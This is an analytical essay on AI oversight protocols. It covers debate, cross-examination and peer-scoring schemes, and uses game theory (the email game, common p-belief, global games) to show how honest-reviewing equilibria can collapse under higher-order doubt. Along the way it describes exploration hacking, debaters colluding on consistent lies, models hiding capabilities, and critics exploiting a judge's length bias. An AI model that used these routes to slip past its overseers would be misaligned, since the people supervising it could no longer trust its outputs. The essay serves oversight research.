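# The fragility of equilibrium-based AI oversight under higher-order uncertainty

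## Oversight protocols, equilibria and beliefs about beliefs

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI models whose work people cannot reliably check. Developers train modern language models partly by having a judge score their answers and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the judge is a busy person or an older, weaker model, some wrong answers will score well, and training will then push the model towards whatever fools the judge, which researchers call reward hacking.

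One response is to bring in more models under an *oversight protocol*, a set of rules by which AI models make, attack or score claims so that a weaker judge can reward correct answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes the basic idea, one language model checking another, as a default tool of AI oversight.

The theory behind these protocols comes largely from game theory. A typical guarantee is that honesty is an equilibrium of the game between the models, meaning roughly that no model gains by lying as long as the others stay honest. A model reasoning this way needs some expectation about what the others will do, and they need expectations about it. Game theorists have shown that some equilibria vanish once the players become slightly unsure what the others believe, while others survive much larger doubts. How well a protocol's guarantee holds up under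 such uncertainty therefore depends on which kind of equilibrium it uses.

### Three families of protocol

Debate before a judge is the best-known family of oversight protocols. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes two models that each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the winner. Each model maximises its own chance of winning, so the game is zero-sum. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks, and so on until they reach a statement the judge can assess unaided. The exchange follows one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, and if both sides play well, that path is evidence about the whole tree. In the idealised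 version, the judge can run only polynomial-time checks (roughly, checks whose running time does not explode as the question grows). Such a judge can settle problems in the complexity class P alone, and everything in PSPACE, which includes perfect play in turn-limited Go, with the help of optimal debaters.

All of this rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical matter. If it holds, they hope that in *all* Nash equilibria of the game both models try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and that ordinary training can find something close to such an equilibrium and stay there. The word "all" matters because in a game with one honest equilibrium and one dishonest one, the outcome would depend on luck or the details of training. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored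 in AI Debate?*, likewise define a debate as truth-promoting if every Nash equilibrium leads to a correct answer. In their simplest model, where each argument reveals one feature of the world, N rounds are enough for any question that depends on at most N features. For real judges, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helps humans, while its effects on weaker language models range from significant improvements to losses of accuracy.

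In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) adapted cross-examination from the courtroom by having one model question another about a claim for up to five turns, then accept or reject the claim. The premise is that a false claim tends to contradict other things the same model will say. For example, one model claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera but answered "Hymenaeus" under questioning, so the examiner rejected the claim. With the models of 2023, the method caught over 70% of false claims, and more than 80% of its rejections were right. These results measure detection in a setting without a game or an equilibrium, because neither model was rewarded or penalized. The setup becomes a game when a designer rewards the examiner for successful challenges and penalizes it for false alarms. Cross-examination is also useful within debates. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An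 alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, note that it prevents a debater from using one term in two senses to make each step of an invalid argument look valid.

The third family has no judge of the content and scores models by each other's answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts one version to language models. An "expert" model, which may be tiny, predicts one participant's answer, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer was read is rewarded by how much it increased the log-probability that the expert gave to the first participant's actual answer. The idea is that honest, informative answers help predict other answers and made-up ones don't. In one experiment, training on rewards from an expert with 0.135 billion parameters restored most of the truthfulness that a model with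 8 billion parameters had lost to malicious fine-tuning. The formal claim is that if all the models share the same prior, meaning the same starting probabilities about who will answer what, then honest answering by everyone is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium has a higher expected payoff for any player. Qiu and colleagues call the shared prior unrealistic, and they prove an approximate version of the result for large, diverse pools of models whose priors differ.

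### A safety case that needs an equilibrium

Buhl and colleagues show how much weight an equilibrium can end up carrying. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. The developer trains the agent by debate and then has to defend four claims:

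1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium the agent errs in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate from drifting after deployment.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

The second claim depends on the first, which is hard to establish. An efficient pair of models that plays the equilibrium has to exist, and training has to have converged to the global equilibrium rather than a local one. A model might prevent this, for example, by avoiding a strategy that would earn high reward, so that training never reinforces it. This is called exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues write that they do not yet know how to rule it out robustly, and they call this a major gap.

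The debaters' equilibrium is defined over model weights, or policies, rather than over the moves in a single debate. Neither debater could raise its expected payoff by switching to a different policy. Training could in principle reach such an equilibrium without either model reasoning about the other, because each has adjusted to the other many times. Results about what players believe of each other therefore matter more when the players reach the equilibrium by reasoning than when they reach it through training.

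Training debaters against each other may not make them honest. Irving and colleagues worried about cycles in which both debaters learn honesty, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that goes back to lying. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model that solved mathematics problems received a reward of r, the share of a weaker judge's votes in its favour, and its critic received 1 − r. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and it held up under further training while the baseline's declined. But in preliminary runs with no word limit on critiques, the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias towards long text, so those runs were not converging to honesty. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be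 at the centre of any theory of scalable oversight, and cases like this one support that argument. Training by itself also leaves a gap, because a deployed model meets partners and situations that its training did not contain, and there it has to rely on its expectations.

### A game between two reviewers

A very small game shows what those expectations can do. Two models review the same answer. Each either flags it as flawed or passes it, without seeing what the other does. If the answer is flawed, a shared flag pays each reviewer M, a lone flag costs the reviewer that raised it L, and passing pays nothing. One can picture a judge too weak to assess an objection on its merits, who acts when two reviewers raise it and treats a single flag as a false alarm. With M = 1 and L = 2 the payoffs for a flawed answer are as follows, reviewer A's first:

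| | B flags | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| **A flags** | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| **A passes** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

If the answer is sound, a reviewer who flags it gets a payoff of −2 whatever the other reviewer does (for example, because the answer's author can rebut the flag). Passing still gives a payoff of 0, so neither reviewer should flag a sound answer.

Suppose the answer is flawed and A thinks B will flag it with probability p. Flagging then earns A an expected p × 1 − (1 − p) × 2 = 3p − 2, which is at least 0 only if p is at least 2/3. In general the threshold is L/(L + M). Both reviewers flagging is an equilibrium, and so is both passing, because in each case neither would gain by switching alone. If both expect a flag, they both flag. If both expect a pass, they both pass, so each earns 0 instead of 1 and the flawed answer goes through.

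In practice, two overseers sometimes both accept a false claim, which *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* calls false agreement. The paper found false agreement on 13.3% of false claims when the overseers judged by their text output. These errors came from shared blind spots rather than strategy, so the figure is evidence that "both pass" happens, but not evidence about incentives.

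The two-reviewer game models rewards for agreement, not win-or-lose debate, where one side's gain is the other's loss and the players have nothing to coordinate on. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both act honestly, but decided that this made matters worse. Without an independent definition of honesty to check against, the debaters could collude by both telling lies that sound consistent.

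### What each guarantee asks a player to believe

Game theory has several standards for which strategy a player should choose. They differ in how much a player must believe about the others to have a reason to follow them. They appear below roughly in order from least to most demanding.

A *dominant strategy* does at least as well as any other, whatever the other players do, so a player that has one doesn't need beliefs about the other players. In the two-reviewer game, passing a sound answer is dominant, but there is no dominant strategy for a flawed answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a debate protocol with a guarantee of this kind. *Completeness* means that a model defending a true claim can win by honest play, no matter what its opponent does. *Soundness* means that the opponent of a false claim can win with overwhelming probability, no matter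 what the defender does. If players care only about winning, a strategy that always wins is dominant.

A player's *security level* is the highest payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. It is the best of the worst-case payoffs across the player's own strategies. The guarantee doesn't depend on the player's beliefs, but a player with good reason to expect more may abandon the strategy that secures it. For a flawed answer, each reviewer's security level is 0, which it secures by passing, so caution conflicts with good oversight. This conflict disappears in a two-player zero-sum game, because every Nash equilibrium gives each player exactly its security level. Kovařík and Carey rely on the consequence that all equilibria of a debate between two given answers have the same value.

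In a *Nash equilibrium* no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Beliefs are not part of this definition, but a player has a reason to do its part only if it expects the others to do theirs. The flawed-answer game has three Nash equilibria: both reviewers flag, both pass, or each flags at random with probability 2/3. A reviewer can know the payoffs exactly and still not know which equilibrium it is in.

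In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player commits to a strategy first, and the other sees it and best-responds. If reviewer A could visibly bind itself to flag the flawed answer, B would do best to flag it too, and both would earn 1. But A has to predict B's reply, and B has to see or work out what A has committed to. The second requirement is the troublesome one in oversight theory. Li and colleagues contrast their guarantee with the one for an earlier protocol, prover-estimator debate, in which one model (Alice) breaks a claim into parts and another (Bob) assigns probabilities to them. Soundness in that protocol means that for every dishonest strategy of Alice's, Bob has a strategy that wins, but not necessarily the same one each time. Bob therefore needs to know Alice's strategy to choose his own. Li and colleagues also hold that training for dominant strategies is much more stable in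 practice.

A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is a set of strategies that form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. Suppose A moves first and B sees the move. "A passes, and B would pass whatever A did" is a Nash equilibrium, since if A flagged, B would pass and A would lose 2. It is not subgame-perfect, because if A did flag, B would earn 1 by flagging and 0 by passing. To rule out this equilibrium, A has to believe that B would respond sensibly to a move that B never expected to see. Honest debate depends on the same kind of response. Debaters stay honest because a lie would be refuted, but when all debaters are honest, nobody practises the refutation. The training cycle that worried Irving and colleagues is a failure of this unpractised response.

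Finally, a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which players have private information and beliefs about each other's. Each player chooses its best strategy given its own information, how likely it thinks each possible state of the others' information is, and what it expects them to do in each. Theorists usually also assume a shared prior, meaning that all players start from the same probability distribution and update it on their private information. The peer-scoring theorem of Qiu and colleagues is of this type. It requires a model to expect the others to answer honestly and the expert to hold the same probabilities as the model. If the expert's probabilities were different, an honest answer might not be the one that most improves the expert's prediction.

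A different standard is whether a reasonable player could choose a given action. An action is *rationalizable* if it survives repeated deletion. One first deletes every action that is not a best response to any belief about the others' actions, then every action that is not a best response to any belief about the others' *remaining* actions, and so on until no more can be deleted. This requires players to be rational, to believe the others are, to believe that the others believe it, and so forth, but it does not require them to predict each other's actions correctly. If the answer is sound, only passing survives. If it is flawed, both actions survive, since flagging is the best response to a flag and passing is the best response to a pass. So A may flag because it is confident that B will flag, while B passes because it is confident that A will pass. Both have acted reasonably, but their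 actions are not an equilibrium, and A loses 2.

### Beliefs about beliefs

A will flag only if it is at least two-thirds sure that B will flag, and the same condition applies to B. A's choice therefore depends on what it thinks B believes. A *first-order belief* is a belief about the facts, such as whether the answer is flawed. A *second-order belief* is a belief about another player's first-order beliefs, a third-order belief is about another player's second-order beliefs, and so on. *Higher-order beliefs* are those of the second order and above.

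Beliefs about beliefs can change behaviour even when everyone has the facts right. Suppose both reviewers have spotted the flaw, but A thinks there is a 40% chance that B missed it. In that case B would think the answer is sound and pass. Even if B always flags a flaw it has spotted, A's expected payoff from flagging is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so A passes.

The same failure can occur when the doubt is one level higher. Suppose A is certain that B spotted the flaw, but thinks there is a 40% chance that B is in the position just described, where B assigns a 40% probability to A having missed it. A reviewer in that position passes, as the sum above shows. A therefore faces the same probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, expects at most −0.2 from flagging, and also passes. The flaw still goes through, even though both reviewers know the answer is flawed and A knows that B knows. The same argument can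 be repeated at each higher level.

A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end, which rules out every such doubt. The textbook way to produce common knowledge is a public announcement, which each player hears and sees the others hear. A weaker notion, common p-belief, replaces "knows" with "believes with probability at least p" at every level. Common knowledge that the answer is flawed removes the obstacle to flagging it, but does not force the reviewers to do so, because "both pass" remains an equilibrium.

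An endless list of beliefs is awkward to work with, so game theorists encode it in a *type*, a full description of a player's payoffs, information and beliefs of every order. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents. When there are several agents, an agent's type consists of the actions it can execute, its payoffs and its hierarchy of beliefs. The lowest level of the hierarchy is a probability distribution over the state of the world and the other agents' possible actions and payoffs. The next level is a distribution over all of that together with the others' lowest-level beliefs, and each further level adds the others' beliefs from the level below. The levels must be consistent, meaning that a higher-order belief must reduce to the lower-order one when the extra detail is removed. The infinite hierarchy can then be represented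 as a single distribution over the state of the world and the other agents' types. A reviewer with no doubts about its partner and a reviewer with the 40% doubt described above are therefore different types, even if they read the same answer and found the same flaw.

Bergemann and colleagues offer the framework as a benchmark and concede that current AI agents may lack sophisticated higher-order beliefs, writing that "we simply don't know." They also allow that an AI's "preferences" may only be shorthand for stable, coherent choices. Beliefs can be read the same way, so that a model believes its partner will probably flag if it makes the choices that a player who held that belief would make.

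### What one model may doubt about another

One model may be uncertain about another's goals. Bergemann and colleagues assume that training gives a model preferences that its designers cannot read off, and another model may be no better at inferring them. A reviewer might therefore suspect that its partner prefers that the flawed answer pass.

Doubt can also arise about the partner's ability, since it may be unable to find the flaw or may pretend to be. Bergemann and colleagues treat such pretence as one-sided, because an agent can hide a capability it has but cannot fake one it lacks. In debate, a debater that is much stronger than its opponent may tell lies the opponent cannot refute. Irving and colleagues propose to address this by using the same weights for both debaters.

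However, two copies of a model with identical weights can still have different information. Kenton and colleagues trained a single model in both roles, but each role reasoned privately before writing its visible answer, so neither could see reasoning the other had left out. One remedy Irving and colleagues suggested is to give each debater access to the other's activations, the internal numbers the network computes. Intentional lies would then be trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

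The last doubt is whether the other model thinks the game is real, a doubt with no close counterpart in most economic games. AI agents may be uncertain whether they face a test or actual deployment, and Bergemann and colleagues point out that their conclusion depends on how realistic the evaluation is. If A suspects that B sees the review as an exercise in which the stated rewards will never arrive, A can no longer use those rewards to predict what B will do, even if B's own view of the review is correct.

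In the two-reviewer game, all four doubts combine into one number, the probability that the other reviewer flags. Suppose A is 90% sure that B wants flaws found, and equally sure that B can find this one, that B has noticed it and that B takes the game seriously. If the four are independent and B flags only when all of them hold, the probability that B flags is 0.9⁴, about 0.656. This is below the threshold of 0.667, so A passes.

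## The email game: many confirmations are not common knowledge

In the examples so far, the doubts that kept the two reviewers from flagging were large, at 40%, and only one or two levels up the hierarchy of beliefs. A doubt of 1% can have the same effect if the reviewers communicate in a particular way. Game theorists call this result the email game, which grew out of an older puzzle about two generals.

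### Two generals and a messenger

Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only by sending a messenger, whom the enemy may capture, and neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, credit the puzzle to Gray (1978) and show that the generals never attack, even if every message gets through.

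Suppose the first general sends "attack at dawn" and the message arrives. The second general now knows the plan, but the first doesn't know this, so the second sends an acknowledgement. The second then doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and so on. Each delivery adds only one level of knowledge. No number of messages is enough. Suppose instead that k messages are too few but k + 1 are enough. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only attack together, the receiver must attack even if it didn't arrive. The last message therefore made no difference, so k messages were enough, which contradicts the assumption.

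*Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) adds probabilities and payoffs to the generals' story, and first assumes that both generals obey orders. When messages are rarely lost, the best orders are for the first general to attack whenever he learns that the enemy is unprepared, and for the second to attack if he receives at least one message. If 1% of messages are lost, they attack together 99% of the times that the enemy is unprepared. Coordination fails when each general decides for himself after the messages stop, and each would rather the other attacked alone than do so himself. The generals could still coordinate if they could bind themselves in advance or had the same payoffs. Two AI models that each maximise their own reward are in the harder position of generals who decide for themselves and have different payoffs.

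### Why nobody flags

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) turns the puzzle into a game in which two players face one of two coordination problems and only one of them learns which. The two-reviewer game has this form, with M = 1 for a shared flag and L = 2 for a lone one. Suppose 40% of answers are flawed, and only reviewer A learns whether a given answer is flawed. If it is, A's computer automatically sends B's computer a message. B's computer confirms receipt, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message is lost independently with probability 0.01. If the answer is sound, neither computer sends anything. Each reviewer then sees how many messages its own computer sent, and flags or passes.

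On average 100 messages go out before one is lost, so the reviewers usually end up with dozens of levels of knowledge about the flaw. The first few possible outcomes are these:

| Sent by A, by B | What happened | Probability | A can't rule out | B can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | The answer is sound | 0.6000 | nothing else | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | A's first message was lost | 0.0040 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
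| 1, 1 | B's first confirmation was lost | 0.0040 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |
| 2, 1 | A's second message was lost | 0.0039 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The proof that nobody flags works down the table.

1. *A has sent nothing.* A knows that the answer is sound, and flagging a sound answer costs 2 whatever B does, so A passes.
2. *B has sent nothing.* Either the answer is sound (probability 0.6) or it is flawed and A's message went missing (0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004). B therefore thinks it is sound with probability 0.6/0.604, about 0.993. Even if A always flags flawed answers, a flag earns B at most 0.007 × 1 − 0.993 × 2, about −1.98. B passes.
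3. *A has sent one message and heard nothing back.* A knows that the answer is flawed. Either its message went missing (0.01), or the message arrived and B's confirmation went missing (0.99 × 0.01). The first explanation has probability 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0099) = 1/(2 − 0.01), about 0.5025, and if it is right then B has sent nothing and passes, by step 2. Even if B would certainly flag otherwise, a flag earns A at most 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2, about −0.51. A passes.
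4. *B has sent one message and heard nothing further.* B knows about the flaw and knows that A knows. But with probability 0.5025 B's confirmation went missing, so that A is in the position of step 3 and passes. Flagging is again worth at most −0.51, and B passes.

The same argument applies to every number of messages. A reviewer that has sent n messages assigns probability 0.5025 to its partner being in the position covered by the previous step. The partner passes in that position, so the reviewer passes too. Even if both reviewers know of the flaw, know that the other knows, and so on for a hundred levels, they still pass the flawed answer.

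Theorists call this kind of argument *contagion*. The payoffs force A to pass in only one case, when the answer is sound. B can't tell that case from the one where the first message was lost, so B passes in both. Passing then spreads, step by step, to cases where both reviewers know the answer is flawed. Each step rules out flagging only where it could not be worthwhile, so passing is the only rationalizable choice for either reviewer, whatever the message count. If the flaw were common knowledge, "both flag" would be an equilibrium.

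A more reliable connection doesn't help. With a loss rate of one in a million, the crucial probability is 1/(2 − 0.000001), which is still above a half, because a reviewer that hears nothing always thinks it slightly more likely that its own message was lost than that the reply was. The result also doesn't depend on flaws being less common than sound answers. If 95% of answers were flawed, B would still assign probability 0.84 to the answer being sound after hearing nothing, and step 2 would still hold. Morris and Shin make the general point that the "forced" state can be arbitrarily unlikely, provided that lost messages are rare enough.

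One can dispute how paradoxical this is. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, points out that the players face the whole infinite table of outcomes at any positive loss rate, but only two outcomes when the loss rate is exactly zero: "sound" and "flawed, with confirmations going on forever". On that view, behaviour changes abruptly at zero because the players' information does, and a long string of confirmations was never close to common knowledge.

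### The price of a lone flag

Step 3 depends on the payoffs. Suppose the penalty for a lone flag, or for flagging a sound answer, is 0.5 instead of 2. The belief a reviewer needs before it flags, L/(L + M), falls from 2/3 to 1/3. If B flags whenever the message arrived, a reviewer A that has heard nothing back now expects 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 0.5, about 0.25, from flagging. So A flags, and the contagion spreads no further. In the resulting equilibrium, A flags every flaw it learns of, B flags once it has received at least one message, and they flag together on 99% of flawed answers. "Always pass" remains an equilibrium, so the lower penalty makes good oversight possible but does not guarantee it.

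Flagging can survive if L, the loss from a lone flag, is below 0.99M. Above that threshold, contagion eliminates it. The outcome depends on the ratio of L to M, not the size of the stakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* works through the same induction with a gain of 2 and a loss of 4, and nobody takes the risk there either.

A designer who wants to keep L at 2, perhaps to deter frivolous flags, can instead penalize a reviewer that passes while its partner flags. Morris and Shin consider a similar change, in which generals also suffer when they stay home while the other attacks. If the added penalty is also 2, passing is no longer safe, and flagging a known flaw is best when a reviewer thinks its partner will flag with probability at least 0.4. A reviewer that has heard nothing back puts this probability at 0.4975, so flagging is still its best choice. However,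 B is penalized in the 1% of flawed cases where the message never reached it.

### Common p-belief

Changing L from 2 to 0.5 doesn't change what either reviewer knows. If A and B have each sent 50 messages, 99 have arrived, and in both cases a sentence of the form "B knows that A knows that B knows ... that the answer is flawed" is true with 99 "knows" in it. The number of levels of knowledge therefore can't explain why the two cases have different outcomes.

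Monderer and Samet introduced common p-belief in 1989. To find where it holds, we start with the outcomes in which both reviewers believe with probability at least p that the answer is flawed. From these, we keep only the outcomes in which both believe with probability at least p that the outcome is in that set, and we repeat this step indefinitely with each new set. The flaw is common p-belief in the outcomes that are never removed. Liang gives an equivalent test that is often quicker. The flaw is common p-belief in any outcome that belongs to an event during which everyone believes with probability at least p that the answer is flawed, and also believes with probability at least p that the event is happening.

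For p = 2/3, the first set contains every outcome from (1, 1) onwards, where the numbers count messages sent by A and by B. In (1, 1), A assigns a probability of only 0.4975 to B having received anything, so that outcome drops out in the next round. (2, 1) drops out in the round after that, because B can't tell it from (1, 1). Each round removes one more outcome, until every outcome is eventually removed. Morris and Shin show that this happens for every p of 1/2 or more. For p = 1/3, nothing drops out because 0.4975 is above 1/3, so the flaw is common 1/3-belief as soon as the first message arrives.

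This matters for behaviour because a rule such as "flag when the flaw is common p-belief" can be self-enforcing. When a reviewer flags under this rule, it believes with probability at least p that its partner is flagging too, so it has a reason to flag if p is at least L/(L + M). Morris and Shin state the general result, a special case of Monderer and Samet's, which applies to "both flag". If a strategy profile of a finite game is a strict equilibrium under common knowledge of the payoffs (each player would do strictly worse by deviating), then for some p below 1 it is still an equilibrium under common p-belief.

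The word "finite" matters because, with a continuous range of scores, a reward for matching alone can be fragile even under common 0.99-belief. Suppose the reviewers each give a severity score anywhere between 0 and 1 and lose the square of the difference between their scores. Flawed and sound answers are equally common, A sees which this one is, and B gets a reading that is wrong 1% of the time. Each reviewer does best to report the average of the other's possible scores, with 99% of the weight on the score the other gives if B's reading is correct. The gap between A's scores for flawed and sound answers must be 0.98 times B's gap, and B's gap must be 0.98 times A's. Both gaps must therefore be zero, so the scores carry no information about the answer. Morris and Shin derive this for two people choosing where to meet on a long street, and the result holds even if both would be better off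 if their choices tracked the facts. Rewarding accuracy as well as agreement would change this calculation.

There is more than one way to replace "knows" with "believes with probability p", and the differences can matter for training. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) shows that the version relevant to equilibrium analysis differs from the version relevant to players who repeatedly adjust to each other's past behaviour.

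### Fewer messages, or voluntary ones

One remedy is to switch off the confirmations, so that A's computer sends a single message and B's computer sends nothing back. A never expects a reply, so it learns nothing from not getting one. It believes with probability 0.99 that B knows of the flaw, and the expected value of flagging is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97. The flaw is common 0.99-belief whenever the message arrives, and both reviewers can flag. Morris and Shin conclude that generals who used the endless confirmations would be "exceptionally foolish", and that the email game matters mainly where players cannot avoid an information structure of this kind.

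A cap on the number of messages also helps, but less. De Jaegher (2007), in *Efficient Communication in the Electronic Mail Game*, restates Rubinstein's game with a last possible message and finds an equilibrium in which the players take the risk only if they have received every message they could have. In the two-reviewer game, both would flag a flawed answer with probability 0.99 when the cap is one message, 0.90 when it is ten and 0.37 when it is a hundred. *Beneficial long communication in the multiplayer electronic mail game* reports that in larger groups, allowing more confirmations can instead raise the chance of acting together, because players may settle on needing only a few of them.

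The computers in Rubinstein's game send messages automatically. In *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, Binmore and Samuelson (2001) made messages voluntary and had them reduce payoffs, and found several equilibria. In one, players ignore messages, in another a single message is enough, and in others they exchange long strings of messages. Evolutionary stability, roughly a population's ability to resist a few players who do something else, rules out the equilibrium in which players ignore messages but not those with long strings.

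De Jaegher argues that the long strings of confirmations survive only because a player must receive a message before it can send the next one. Without that restriction, a player that missed a message could send a false acknowledgement. To deter this, its partner would have to play safe and still send the expected reply, since a missing reply would lead the cheat to play safe as well. But sending another message lowers the payoff of a player that has decided to play safe, so the threat isn't credible. A false acknowledgement is also better read as a sign that its sender still wants to coordinate. Only equilibria with at most one confirmation pass standard refinements. Morris (2002), in *Faulty Communication*, is more cautious and writes that Rubinstein's conclusion "may be robust" to strategic decisions about whether to communicate. Morris also finds that it holds under more realistic timing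 and for larger groups that meet publicly but never all at once. In oversight, which argument applies is partly up to the designer, who decides whether the protocol requires models to acknowledge each other's messages.

### Letting both reviewers see the same thing

Another remedy is to send messages through a server. If the server sends each reviewer one message about the flaw, and each message has an independent 1% chance of being lost, a reviewer that receives one is 99% sure that its partner has too. Even a relay with confirmations is less damaging than a direct exchange. In an exercise from Liang's lecture notes, two agents report to a server, which replies to both only if it receives both reports, and each reply prompts another report. Once an agent has received a reply, a later silence has four about equally likely explanations, and the partner has received fewer replies than the agent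 in only one of them. Contagion then requires L > 3M, so coordination can survive with L = 2 and M = 1.

A public record can do more to establish common knowledge. Halpern and Moses note that when processors get all their knowledge from a shared memory, any fact they all know is also common knowledge. They contrast a father who tells a group of children something each already knows with one who tells each child privately. Only the public announcement lets the children draw new conclusions about each other.

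Partial visibility has a weaker effect. Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2015), in *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game*, let each player observe, with noise, how many messages the other received. If these observations are accurate enough, many equilibria appear in which the players coordinate. In the best of these, one player relies mainly on its own messages and the other mainly on its observation of its partner's. Never taking the risk is still an equilibrium.

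If a message is certain to arrive but takes either one or two seconds, its content never becomes common knowledge in the strict sense, because the two players never come to know it at the same moment. Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, propose a definition based on what one player knows when sending the message and the other knows when receiving it. Under this definition, common knowledge does arise. They don't claim the same for the email game, where messages can be lost and common knowledge does fail. Whether a delay does any harm depends on the payoffs. In their example, both generals can prepare safely because the message always arrives well before a fixed deadline. Morris and Shin describe generals who suffer losses for every second that one attacks alone, and there an uncertain delay is enough to prevent any attack. Two reviewers who hand in their verdicts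 at the end of a session are in the same position as the generals with a fixed deadline.

### Doubting that everyone is rational

Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, treats the absurd conclusion as a reason to drop the assumption of common belief in rationality, and leaves the assumptions about the messages unchanged. Step 3 of the proof requires A to believe that B is rational, step 4 requires B to believe that A believes this, and every further step adds a level. Someone who has just received a fourth message might think that "after receiving three messages, any sensible person would attack", and attack too. Lederman finds this reasoning perfectly sensible, and people in laboratory versions of the game often do coordinate after a few messages.

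The supporting model uses the same payoffs as the two-reviewer game and a message loss rate of 10%. One type of A flags after a single unanswered message, even though it expects to lose. One type of B thinks there is a 60% chance that it faces this A, so its expected payoff from flagging after one message is 7/19 (about 0.37), and it flags rationally. Other types can then flag rationally after two messages. A single irrational type is enough to let the others flag rationally, even if neither actual player is of that type.

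By the same calculation, with a loss rate of 1%, B can flag after the first message if it thinks there is only a 34% chance or more that A flags every flaw without waiting for confirmation, and that A otherwise waits for one. A developer might try to create that expectation by training some reviewers to flag every flaw they find. But doubts about rationality don't always favour coordination. If B also thinks there is a 10% chance that A never flags, the required chance rises from 34% to 44%. Lederman shows that rational players *can* coordinate in the email game without common belief in rationality, but doesn't show that they will.

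### What resembles the email game in a cross-examination

The full effect requires that messages between the models are private and sometimes fail, that each model has to infer a failure from silence, and that the penalty for objecting alone exceeds the reward for objecting together. Two agents working in separate sessions over an unreliable channel could meet these conditions, particularly if each withholds its verdict until the other has acknowledged the last point. Cohen and colleagues set a limit of five turns. If each turn consists of a question and a reply, that allows ten messages, and at a loss rate of 1% there is about a 90% chance that all ten arrive.

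A shared transcript removes most of the problem. In the coordination game of *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), each language-model agent sees only a fixed prompt and a public transcript. The agents take turns adding a choice, a confidence level and a one-sentence justification to the transcript, so each can read what the others have said. The transcript needn't be perfectly reliable. If each of two reviewers independently has a 1% chance of missing an entry, for example because its context was cut short, an entry that both have read is common 0.99-belief. However, the agents in that game aren't told how many of them are corrupted or which ones, so they can know what everyone said and still be unsure what the others want.

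Hidden reasoning is harder to classify. If B reads A's objection in the transcript and privately finds it unconvincing, A faces an ordinary doubt about B, like the 40% doubts earlier, which doesn't depend on a chain of lost messages. But private reasoning may also give each reviewer a different, slightly noisy estimate of how serious the flaw is. Morris and Shin point to work by Carlsson and van Damme in which two players each receive a noisy private signal of the payoffs. The same unravelling occurs there, even though the players send no messages.

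## Global games: which equilibrium small noise selects

A game with noisy private signals of this kind is called a *global game*, a term from van Damme and Carlsson's *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993). The payoffs are drawn at random from a range of possible games, and each player observes the result with a small private error. Economists use such games mostly to study bank runs and currency crises. Anand and König explain in *Multiple equilibria?* (2026) that many classic models of these events have a good and a bad equilibrium under the same conditions, and that adding a little noise to what people observe leaves only one.

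In the email game, doubt could only discourage flagging, because the payoffs forced a reviewer to pass in one case but never forced it to flag. A global game has some cases where a reviewer must pass and others where it must flag, so doubt can also lead both reviewers to flag.

### A cutoff at one half

Let t be the severity of the flaw, and set M = t and L = 1 − t. Each reviewer then gains t from a shared flag, loses 1 − t from a lone flag, and gets 0 from passing. A worse flaw therefore means a larger gain from a shared flag and a smaller loss from a lone one. The earlier example with M = 1 and L = 2 has the same ratio of L to M as t = 1/3.

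If both reviewers knew t exactly, passing would be dominant when t is below 0, because the flaw would be trivial or absent. Flagging would be dominant when t is above 1, because the flaw would be so obvious that even a weak judge would uphold a lone flag. When t is between 0 and 1, "both flag" and "both pass" would both be equilibria.

Now suppose each reviewer sees only its own estimate, which is t plus an error. The two errors are independent and come from the same distribution, and before seeing their estimates, the reviewers consider all severities over a wide range equally likely. In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) work through this game with the same payoffs, but with two investors instead of two reviewers.

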